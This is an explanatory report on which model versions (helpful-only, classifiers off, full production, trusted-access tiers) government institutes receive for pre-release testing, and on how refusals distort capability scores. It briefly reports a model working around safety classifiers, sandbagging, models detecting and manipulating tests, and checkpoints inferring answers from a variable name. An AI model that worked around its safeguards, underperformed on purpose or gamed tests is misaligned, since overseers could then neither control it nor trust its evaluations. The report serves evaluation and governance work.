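# Helpful-Only and Safeguarded Model Variants in Government Pre-Release Testing

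## The protections around a model and the versions testers can receive

Before a company releases a frontier AI model (one at or near the limit of what current systems can do), a government institute may test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. What the institute can learn depends on the version it receives. The public version has several protections. Some are trained into the model, and others run around it as separate software. A developer can give testers the model with all its protections, the model with some of them switched off, or a different version that does not refuse harmful requests. A configuration is a combination of model weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine how a model responds) and active protections.

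The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are two of the government bodies that do this testing. UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the name change, listed four areas of testing: misuse, chiefly chemical, biological and cyber; effects on individuals and society, such as whether a system can manipulate people's beliefs; autonomous action that might limit human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. It also warned that the science was too new for the institute's results to certify that a system is safe. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce and concentrates on national security. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding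 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, experts from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations. Both institutes test by agreement with developers, so what testers receive depends partly on what developers will provide.

Testers assess how capable a model is and whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards here are all the measures, in the model and around it, meant to prevent misuse or unauthorised action. Developers link capability and safeguards in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, first concludes that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and then argues separately that its safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

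Testers need one version of a model without its protections, to measure what it can do, and another with them in place, to find out whether they work.

### A harmful request on its way through a deployed system

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a model to find an unknown flaw in a popular web browser and write a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of a computer.

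The developer, or a company that has built a product on the model, usually puts a system prompt in front of the request. This block of standing instructions sets the model's role and may rule out certain subjects. It is only text, so anyone who controls the deployment can rewrite it, but it can still mislead a tester. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because of a constraint in the system prompt rather than a lack of ability. The paper therefore places the system prompt in the most basic tier of information that a developer might share with evaluators.

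When the model then processes the request, its refusal training takes effect. This training teaches a model to decline harmful requests or to answer them only in a safe form. A plain request for a browser exploit will probably fail at this point, so determined attackers use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. The most useful are universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with none of the surrounding protections active, using a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to break GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, letting about one in twelve through, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. On severe biological prompts, Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The older model's scores look worse than its everyday behaviour would, because the prompts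 were written to target earlier models.

Those that get through meet the safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a separate system that checks inputs, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block a harmful exchange. Astra has several, and they work in stages:

- A fast classifier decides whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry at all.
- If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, sorts the reply into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.
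- For higher-risk uses, further classifiers watch patterns in the model's internal activations while it generates an answer. When the patterns suggest that harmful content is on its way, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has decided whether to block the answer or let it continue.

The classifiers serve as a backstop when refusals fail, and they also restrict some work that the model's training permits, including large-scale vulnerability research by users OpenAI has not vetted. For biology, OpenAI trained the refusals and the classifiers separately, so that a weakness in one would be less likely to recur in the other.

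Safeguards can reroute a flagged request instead of blocking it. TechSpot reported that when the guardrails on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 trigger, the system silently passes the query to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers it. Anyone who ran a cyber test through that system without knowing about the rerouting could record Opus 4.8's scores as Fable 5's.

Monitoring takes place during the exchange. One monitor for Astra reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before and between its actions) and its actions. It checks for conduct outside the user's instructions, such as an unauthorised transfer of data, and can pause or end the conversation. It is designed mainly to detect the model's own misbehaviour rather than a user's bad intentions. OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs in parallel with the model's work. A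 monitor may also catch failures in the other layers of protection. Anthropic reported that internal monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers.

Account enforcement is meant to deal with an attacker who tries again the next day with different wording. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for closer automated review and sometimes for human review. It can then apply stricter blocking to the account, cut off its access to advanced cyber or biological capabilities, or ban it. A business that offers the model to its own customers can attach an identifier to each of them, so that OpenAI can act against one person without interrupting service for the others. In biology, OpenAI relies heavily on the cumulative effect of these obstacles. It worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer, on the hypothesis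 that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Testers cannot check that hypothesis by sending isolated prompts to a model.

### What a developer can switch off

Most of these layers are separate from the model. A developer can change the system prompt, leave out the classifiers and exempt a tester's account from enforcement without retraining the model. UK AISI has used such an arrangement. Its *Incident Report*, on a cyber evaluation of July 2026, describes the institute as a "trusted testing partner" that can disable developers' cyber classifiers, and notes that the public cannot obtain the models in that state. Safeguards can also be set somewhere between on and off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of Astra with safeguards in "observation-only mode", which presumably means that they recorded what happened and did not intervene.

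Refusal training cannot be switched off in the same way, because its effects are spread through the weights, so removing it requires different weights. The developer can supply a version that did not go through this training, or it can let the tester fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the tester chooses. If the developer does neither, testers have to get around the refusals with their own jailbreaks, which takes time and may not work.

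OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which rules out most dual-use cyber work (work that serves attackers and defenders alike). This behaviour is in the weights, but OpenAI can activate it at serving time for accounts it considers higher risk. Two testers with identical weights could therefore see different rates of refusal, which makes "the production model" a slightly inexact description.

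### The four main configurations

A helpful-only model is a version of a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. AISI contrasts it with the "Helpful, Honest and Harmless" version released to the public. For a capability test, the classifiers must also be off, since they would otherwise block answers that the helpful-only model would give. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused the tasks, so Anthropic could not measure its ability. Anthropic was able to test the helpful-only version, and found that it remained well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. Helpful-only models can differ in which requests they will follow. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tested Astra for biological risks, used a checkpoint labelled "bio-railfree", which suggests that the developer had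 removed refusals for biology in particular.

The production model with classifiers off has the weights the developer intends to release, including refusal training, but lacks the external filters. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in this form, with its cyber classifiers disabled. Such a model still refuses many harmful requests, but if it complies with one, nothing outside the model blocks the answer.

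Ordinary users interact with the full production system, which includes the production model and its classifiers, monitoring and account controls. Charnock and colleagues observe that these protections can hide the upper limit of what a model can do, and that query rate limits may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics.

A trusted-access tier is a release with relaxed safeguards, limited to vetted users. One example is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic offered it first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak Blue, and the company's figures show how much a change of configuration can affect results. On a set of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is real, Astra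 completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that imitate an attack to test a defence, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The tier still has substantial protections. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate evaluation with a wider range of cyber requests, and OpenAI continues to monitor vetted users and block the most dangerous categories of request.

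### Why "safeguards removed" is ambiguous

Public accounts of government testing seldom make these distinctions. NIST writes that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have "reduced or removed safeguards", which could equally describe a helpful-only model or the production model with its classifiers off. "Reduced" could also cover something like a trusted-access tier.

Company documents have the same problem. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks "without the safeguards we use in production". The purpose was to measure refusal training, so the model must still have had it, and "safeguards" here means only the outer layers. AISI was more careful when it listed what evaluators need, naming the helpful-only version, the version for release and the ability to turn safeguards on and off as separate items. Charnock and colleagues also list the helpful-only model and the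 option to disable classifiers as different kinds of access.

The same test result can mean very different things for a helpful-only model and for a production model with its classifiers off. Suppose an institute reports that a model with its safeguards removed did badly on a test of biological knowledge. If this was a helpful-only model, the low score is evidence of limited ability. If it was the production model with classifiers off, the model may have refused questions it could have answered. Now suppose the institute reports that the model readily helped with an attack. This is expected of a helpful-only model and has no bearing on how safe the public release will be. In the production model, it points to a gap in refusal training that the classifiers would have to cover.

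The table below shows how far each of the four configurations lets testers answer the two questions. "Fully" means that the configuration itself does not prevent testers from answering the question. A single test may still not settle it, because results also depend on time and on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. For this reason, OpenAI treats its capability results for Astra as a lower bound.

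| Configuration | Weights | Protections around the model | How capable is the model? | Do the safeguards hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Separate version without refusals | Off | Fully | Not at all |
| Production model with classifiers off | Release version | Classifiers off | Partly: refusals can lower the score | Partly: refusal training only |
| Full production system | Release version | All on | Partly: success proves an ability, failure may only reflect a block | Fully |
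| Trusted-access tier | Release version | Relaxed in some areas | Partly: most informative in the areas the tier opens up | Partly: the tier's own safeguards, not those of the public release |

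## What frameworks, rules and standards ask to be tested

A developer that wants to release a model under its own safety framework usually has to defend one of two claims. The first is that the model is below the capability threshold, so the framework does not require stronger safeguards. The second is that the safeguards are good enough for a model that has crossed the threshold, or might have.

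To conclude that a model is below the threshold, testers have to put an upper limit on what it can do, so they need the least restricted version available. Showing that a model is above the threshold is easier, since a success counts even with some protections on. For example, the benchmark results that OpenAI published when it designated Astra as Critical came from Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's trusted-access tier.

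The claim that safeguards are adequate is about the system people will use, so the evidence has to come from that system or its parts.

### The version for capability tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

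To test whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI tries to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract from it. Its testers use the most capable system settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks. They also use a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the tests, which OpenAI says "may require a separate model variant".

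OpenAI's rule requires a result without specifying how to achieve it. A helpful-only model would meet it, but so would a production model that happened not to refuse the test questions. Knowing that OpenAI followed its framework is therefore not enough to establish which version it tested. The rule mentions only refusals, but OpenAI's stated aim of reaching the adversary's full capability seems to imply that the classifiers should also be off.

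The extent of testing should depend on the access outsiders will have. If OpenAI planned to release a model's weights, its testers should fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. OpenAI also calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting users fine-tune it, means the old reports no longer apply.

A model without refusals can still sandbag, meaning that it strategically underperforms on a test. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still researching. It plans to respond by finding elicitation methods that overcome the sandbagging or, failing that, by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it.

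Even a well-run test gives OpenAI only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving after the test is over. This makes it hard for a developer to claim an upper limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote for regulators, describes applying safety margins to account for this. It also reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The margins are especially important because the thresholds are loosely specified. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that the 2025 text does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

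Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy matched levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument for safety.

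The thresholds in Anthropic's policy still describe abilities. The lower of the two biological and chemical thresholds covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one covers systems that could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Any argument that a model lacks these abilities therefore depends on which version of the model the evidence comes from.

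Pre-release tests alone cannot show whether some thresholds have been met, whichever configuration of the model is tested. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier rate and automation plausibly accounted for much of the increase. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement also includes a sustained speed-up in the development of new models. An outside tester could provide evidence of a model's research skills, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the company's own records.

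### What counts as adequate safeguards

OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI calls this approach "flawed" but does not spell out why. One apparent reason is that capability tests mostly ask for things directly. A protected model will refuse many of these requests and score badly, but a low score is weak evidence that the model would resist a jailbreak. To judge safeguards, testers therefore need both the deployed system and tests that go beyond direct requests.

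Under the current method, OpenAI identifies the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm and the safeguards that would prevent it. For each safeguard, it chooses how to measure effectiveness and what level the safeguard must reach. For harm by malicious users, it can rely on one or more of the claims in the table below. Red-teaming means having people or programs act as attackers. The table's last column is an inference from the kinds of evidence OpenAI lists.

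| Claim | Examples of OpenAI's evidence | What an outside tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get the harmful help | Red-teaming, measured by success for a given amount of resources; jailbreak bounties and benchmarks | The production model, with its classifiers on and off |
| Monitoring stops users before they do unacceptable harm | Accuracy of each detection system; speed of human review; time taken to fix a known jailbreak | The full production system and the company's operating records |
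| People with access will not misuse it | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse | Evidence about real users, which no test version can supply |

Testing safeguards one at a time shows where a weakness lies but not how well the layers work together. For example, a jailbreak that defeats the refusals may also confuse a classifier. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards, taken together, "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm in the planned deployment.

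This judgement also depends on the risk that rival companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Inadequate safeguards could therefore become adequate without any change in their test results. A government institute can report how the safeguards performed, but its results alone do not determine whether they meet OpenAI's standard.

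The 2025 text set no standard for safeguards on Critical models, a gap that AI Lab Watch singled out. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified a standard. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it said the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious actors from using the model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. It said they must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. The requirement on unauthorised actions also applies inside OpenAI, where staff and training runs use the model before a public product exists.

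"The deployed system" can therefore refer to different systems at different times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies most on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the model can reach. As employees and then customers gain access, the model's own training and the controls around it become more important. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. Testing only the public product shortly before release would not cover the earlier stages.

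These requirements are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model described in that documentation may be very different from the one an institute later receives.

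Anthropic's standard covers stolen model weights as well as the deployed system. At the lower biological and chemical threshold, it recommends making a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the apps and interfaces through which customers reach the model, so tests of the full production system are directly relevant to this part of the argument. A thief would get the weights without the classifiers, monitoring or account controls, and could train the refusals away, so what a thief could do with the model is closer to what a helpful-only model can do. Developers defend against theft with computer security, which neither refusals nor classifiers can replace.

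At the higher threshold, the recommended argument has to hold against well-resourced teams and explicitly cover modified models. For automated research, it must also cover malicious employees, who may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. An institute that tested only the public product would not examine those tools.

Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone. For the lower threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", and expects this to satisfy the recommendation. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections of at least that strength to more uses. This is a lower bar than the industry recommendation, which is that even a well-resourced team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model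 reliably. An institute could therefore find that Anthropic had followed its plan but had not met its own recommendation for the industry.

The policy also covers sabotage by the model itself. A developer might argue that the model is unable to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, or that it has no tendency to deceive or manipulate people. The first argument is another claim about the upper limit of what a model can do, so it calls for thorough elicitation. The second calls for propensity tests, which look at what a model does unasked. These should be run on the version the company will use, because further training can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

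### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Outside testing is optional under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI commits to working with third parties on capability tests only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of safeguards. The framework names no government tester. It describes the US government as a source of advice on which risks to track and as a partner on nuclear risk, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified. OpenAI makes the release decision itself, and any findings from UK AISI or CAISI serve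 as evidence for it.

OpenAI can do more than its framework requires. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. OpenAI has since given private evaluators a larger role. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get "deep access" to internal models and systems, which can include model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That commitment, as OpenAI describes it, concerns safeguards,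 so it does not by itself entitle anyone to a helpful-only model for measuring capability.

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic centres on its Risk Reports, which combine its evidence on capabilities, threats and protections, and which it aims to have credible independent parties review. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public-benefit mission, has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. In the longer term, Anthropic favours a system in which third parties decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate, possibly under national regulation. Even with that authority, the third parties would need suitable access to a model to check the evidence themselves.

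### Access under the EU Code and AEF-1

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access to models and information, and enough time to use them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Measure 3.5 of the Code calls for access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations and to their chains of thought. If so, the Code comes close to calling for access to a helpful-only model.

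Which version has the "fewest" mitigations depends on which versions the developer has made. A helpful-only model qualifies if there is one. Otherwise, the production model with its classifiers off might qualify, although its refusals could still lower the scores.

A larger difficulty is that Measure 3.5 concerns monitoring after a model has reached the market. METR's (2025) template for companies' safety and security frameworks also puts independent external evaluators under post-market monitoring. Charnock and colleagues argue that signatories probably need to provide the same versions for the full risk assessment as well, because the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. Before release, a developer knows less about how dangerous the unprotected version is. This uncertainty gives it more reason to limit who handles that version, but is also the reason to test while the results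 can still affect the release decision. The argument for earlier access is persuasive as policy, but as a reading of the Code it remains an inference, and its proponents acknowledge that the text is open to interpretation.

According to the same account, Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires evaluators to assess whether safeguards work as planned and whether people can circumvent them, including under adversarial pressure. Evaluators need the protected system for this, so a signatory that supplied only its least protected version would leave this part of the testing undone. Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, though in practice evaluators have often had much less time. It also calls for materials such as the system prompt and past test results where they are relevant.

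AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Access that is sufficient for a capability test may therefore not be sufficient for a test of safeguards. The standard also recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model if its users will be able to, which matches OpenAI's approach to models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the Code describes concretely when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and a tester could therefore disagree about whether "sufficient" access includes a helpful-only model.

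### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make such terms more precise. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The paper matches the levels to the three standards that the Code accepts as "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
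|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only variants; chain of thought; a switch for input and output classifiers | System prompt; list and performance of safeguards; company statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2: grey-box | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over sampling; token probabilities; classifier responses | Inference settings; tool configurations; detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
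| AL3: white-box | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom objective; direct access to classifiers | Full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

A helpful-only model is at the lowest level, alongside ordinary queries, because the levels are based on how far a tester can see into a model, and a tester can query a helpful-only model without seeing inside it. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sends back text. Token probabilities can help someone reconstruct parts of the model's architecture, so developers have a commercial reason to withhold them. That reason does not apply in the same way to a helpful-only model, although a malicious tester could misuse one.

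A developer that follows this scheme must include a helpful-only model in the minimum access it gives testers, even for a minor update. The scheme also shows why "black-box access" is a poor description of what an institute received, since the phrase covers both a test of the public product and a test of a helpful-only model with every classifier off.

The levels also change what testers can learn about classifiers. At AL1, testers can run the same prompts with the classifiers on and off to estimate how much harmful output the classifiers stop. At AL2, they can see how the classifiers respond to each prompt and answer, including which filter caught a request and which let it through. At AL3, they can test a classifier separately from the model. AL2 also improves capability testing, because fine-tuning access lets testers try to remove refusals themselves instead of relying entirely on the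 developer's variant. AL3 would allow them to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods have proved useful on open models, but external evaluators have yet to pilot them on closed ones.

AL1 is labelled minimal, but it includes performance figures for the safety filters and details of their architecture, which the same paper elsewhere counts as "substantial" information. The justification is Appendix 3.3 of the Code, since evaluators can hardly judge safeguards they know little about. The scheme lets testers switch classifiers on and off but gives them no comparable way to test account enforcement, such as how quickly a company notices and bans a persistent attacker. A tester with full AL1 access could therefore be unable to check the part of OpenAI's case that depends on catching users over time.

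### Naming the version in a report

A published result is hard to interpret unless readers know which version of the model was tested. Some developers report only results with safeguards applied. Charnock and colleagues note that this can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that companies should report safety evaluations from both before and after mitigations, so that readers can see what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block.

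Fuller reports can create a security problem because test transcripts may contain hazardous details or reveal weaknesses in the safeguards. STREAM, a reporting template published by McCaslin and colleagues in 2025, lets developers describe their evaluation methods and results more thoroughly without publishing information that poses a security risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that giving evaluators this much detail about internal tests may be the state of the art, so they place it in AL2 rather than in the minimum.

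OpenAI's own commitment is less specific. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deployment, with redactions where necessary. For models above the High threshold, it also promises information about safeguards. The commitment does not separately list the version tested or the protections active during each test. Such details can be reported briefly. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used one sentence to state that the Astra results shown came from Daybreak Blue access and not the default production configuration. Without that sentence, readers might have assumed that any customer could get the same performance.

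US state laws on frontier AI have also led companies to publish documents about their testing. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. The document describes risk tiers, safety margins and how the company weighs the risk that remains after safeguards. It does not specify which model configuration to test, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from independent evaluators. GovAI observes that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's voluntary framework is still more specific than its *Frontier Governance Framework* about model configuration, because only the voluntary framework commits the company to capability tests on a version that rarely refuses.

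## Measuring capability with a helpful-only model

Testers can use a helpful-only model to measure capability without refusals lowering the score. But the public will use a different model, so testers also need to know how the developer made the helpful-only version and how closely its capabilities match those of the release version.

### How developers make one

Developers first train a model at length to predict text, after which it can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. They then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or other models rate highly. If the examples and ratings favor only usefulness, the result is a helpful-only model. To make a model refuse harmful requests, developers add training material, such as harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and penalize harmful answers.

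A developer can leave that extra material out of the later stages of training. Alternatively, it can fine-tune the finished model on full answers to requests the model would normally decline, until the model stops declining them.

Fine-tuning the finished model is cheaper, and because it starts from the weights the developer means to release, the two versions should have similar skills. However, some caution may remain, for example as vague or incomplete answers, and training on a narrow set of examples can damage other abilities. Leaving the safety material out of training avoids the remaining caution but produces a separate model with a different training history. That model may come from an earlier checkpoint or have had less reinforcement learning, and so be weaker at the tasks the testers care about.

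Leaving out only the safety material has probably also become harder. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra spans all of training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Because there is no single safety stage to skip, the developer has to decide which training is for harmlessness and which teaches the model to do its job properly. Training that penalises cheating on tasks could count as either, and a tester would probably want to keep it.

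The system card for Astra gives scores for both versions on several biology tests that OpenAI uses to look for signs of Critical capability. The card calls the unrestricted version "a new helpful-only model" and does not explain how OpenAI trained it.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Helpful-only Astra | Astra with refusal training | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a human protein, SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
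| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammalian cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 13.13 | Not given |
| Choosing the one protein that binds out of five | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% |

In the SHP2 test, the model sees laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations and predicts the results for held-out ones. The coronavirus test uses unpublished data on three newly studied viruses and 35 mammalian receptors. In the evolution test, the model follows a laboratory population day by day and predicts which mutations will appear next.

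The helpful-only version did better on two tests and worse on one, and both versions scored zero on the fourth. Differences this small may be noise, but they show that the helpful-only version does not always score higher. For SHP2, OpenAI put the better of the two scores in its results table. This is sensible when the aim is to find the limit of capability, since a success by either version shows that the model family has the ability. If the difference is noise, using the higher score is the cautious choice.

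The two versions performed similarly partly because OpenAI chose proxies that are not threats in themselves. SHP2 is a well-studied human protein, and the viruses in the evolution test infect only bacteria, so a model trained to refuse dangerous biology is unlikely to refuse such work. The two versions could still differ greatly on openly hazardous tasks, which are the tasks testers need a helpful-only model for.

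On all four tests, both versions were so far below the threshold that the choice between them did not affect the result. The thresholds are more open to doubt, since OpenAI calls those for the first three tests preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It has since retired the protein-binding test, partly because some interim checkpoints inferred from the name of a software variable that each set contained exactly one correct answer.

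### What refusals do to a score

Suppose a test has a threshold of 60%, and a model that attempted every task would succeed on 64% of them. The model is over the threshold. Now suppose refusal training makes it decline 30% of the tasks, regardless of how difficult they are. It attempts the other 70% and succeeds on 64% of those, so its observed score is:

0.7 × 64% = 44.8%

A tester who took this at face value would conclude that the model was comfortably below the threshold.

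Since refusals are usually visible in the transcripts, the tester can try to correct for them. The score is 44.8% if every refused task counts as a failure, and 30 percentage points higher, or 74.8%, if every one counts as a success. The true score must be in that range, but so is the threshold, so the tester can't tell whether the model reaches it. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate, so a tester could usually accept it if the model refused only 2% of tasks.

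Another option is to drop the refused tasks and score the model on the rest. In this example, that gives 44.8 ÷ 70, or 64%, which is correct. This works only because the refusals in the example were unrelated to difficulty. Real refusals are not random, because a model declines the tasks that look most dangerous.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 70 that look harmless and 30 that are openly hazardous, and two models each refuse all 30 hazardous ones. Without refusals, the first model would solve 56 of the harmless-looking tasks and 8 of the hazardous ones, and the second would solve 39 and 25, so both have a true score of 64%. If the tester drops the refused tasks, the score measures ability only on the harmless-looking ones. The first model then scores 80% and the second about 56%, which puts the second under the threshold even though it could do five-sixths of the hazardous tasks and the first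 only about a quarter.

This problem came up in the testing of Astra. For the lower, High threshold in biology, OpenAI reported scores from a model that sometimes refused, rather than from a helpful-only model. It used automated probes to identify the refusals and published two figures, one counting refusals as wrong answers and the other counting them as correct. OpenAI describes the second figure as a conservative upper bound.

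| Test of laboratory skill | Indicative threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Refusals do not affect which side of the threshold Astra is on in three of the tests, but they do in the tacit-knowledge test. Its 60 questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat and ask about things that people normally learn only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has, so it is not surprising that Astra refused so many. The gap between the two figures amounts to 16 questions. Leaving those out would give a score of about 86%, which is above the threshold. But this is a good estimate for the full test only if Astra would do about as well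 on the 16 most sensitive questions as on the other 44, and the test provides no evidence of that.

OpenAI treated the result as over the threshold and rated Astra High in biology as a precaution. An upper bound above the threshold is a good enough reason to apply stronger safeguards, but it cannot show that Astra was below 80%. For that, OpenAI would have needed answers to the refused questions, presumably from a helpful-only model. This may be why OpenAI used such a model for the Critical tests, where it did want to conclude that Astra was below the threshold.

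Counting refusals as successes also makes it hard to compare models. A model that refused every question would get an adjusted score of 100%. Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability.

SecureBio ran its knowledge tests of Astra on a pre-release checkpoint that could still refuse, even though it also had a helpful-only one, and it dropped the questions the model refused. If two models refuse different questions about biological weapons-relevant knowledge or skill, their scores cover different sets of questions. On a test called WCB, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% and Astra scored 61.6%. These percentages can't show whether Astra knows less than its predecessor in this area or refused easier questions than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

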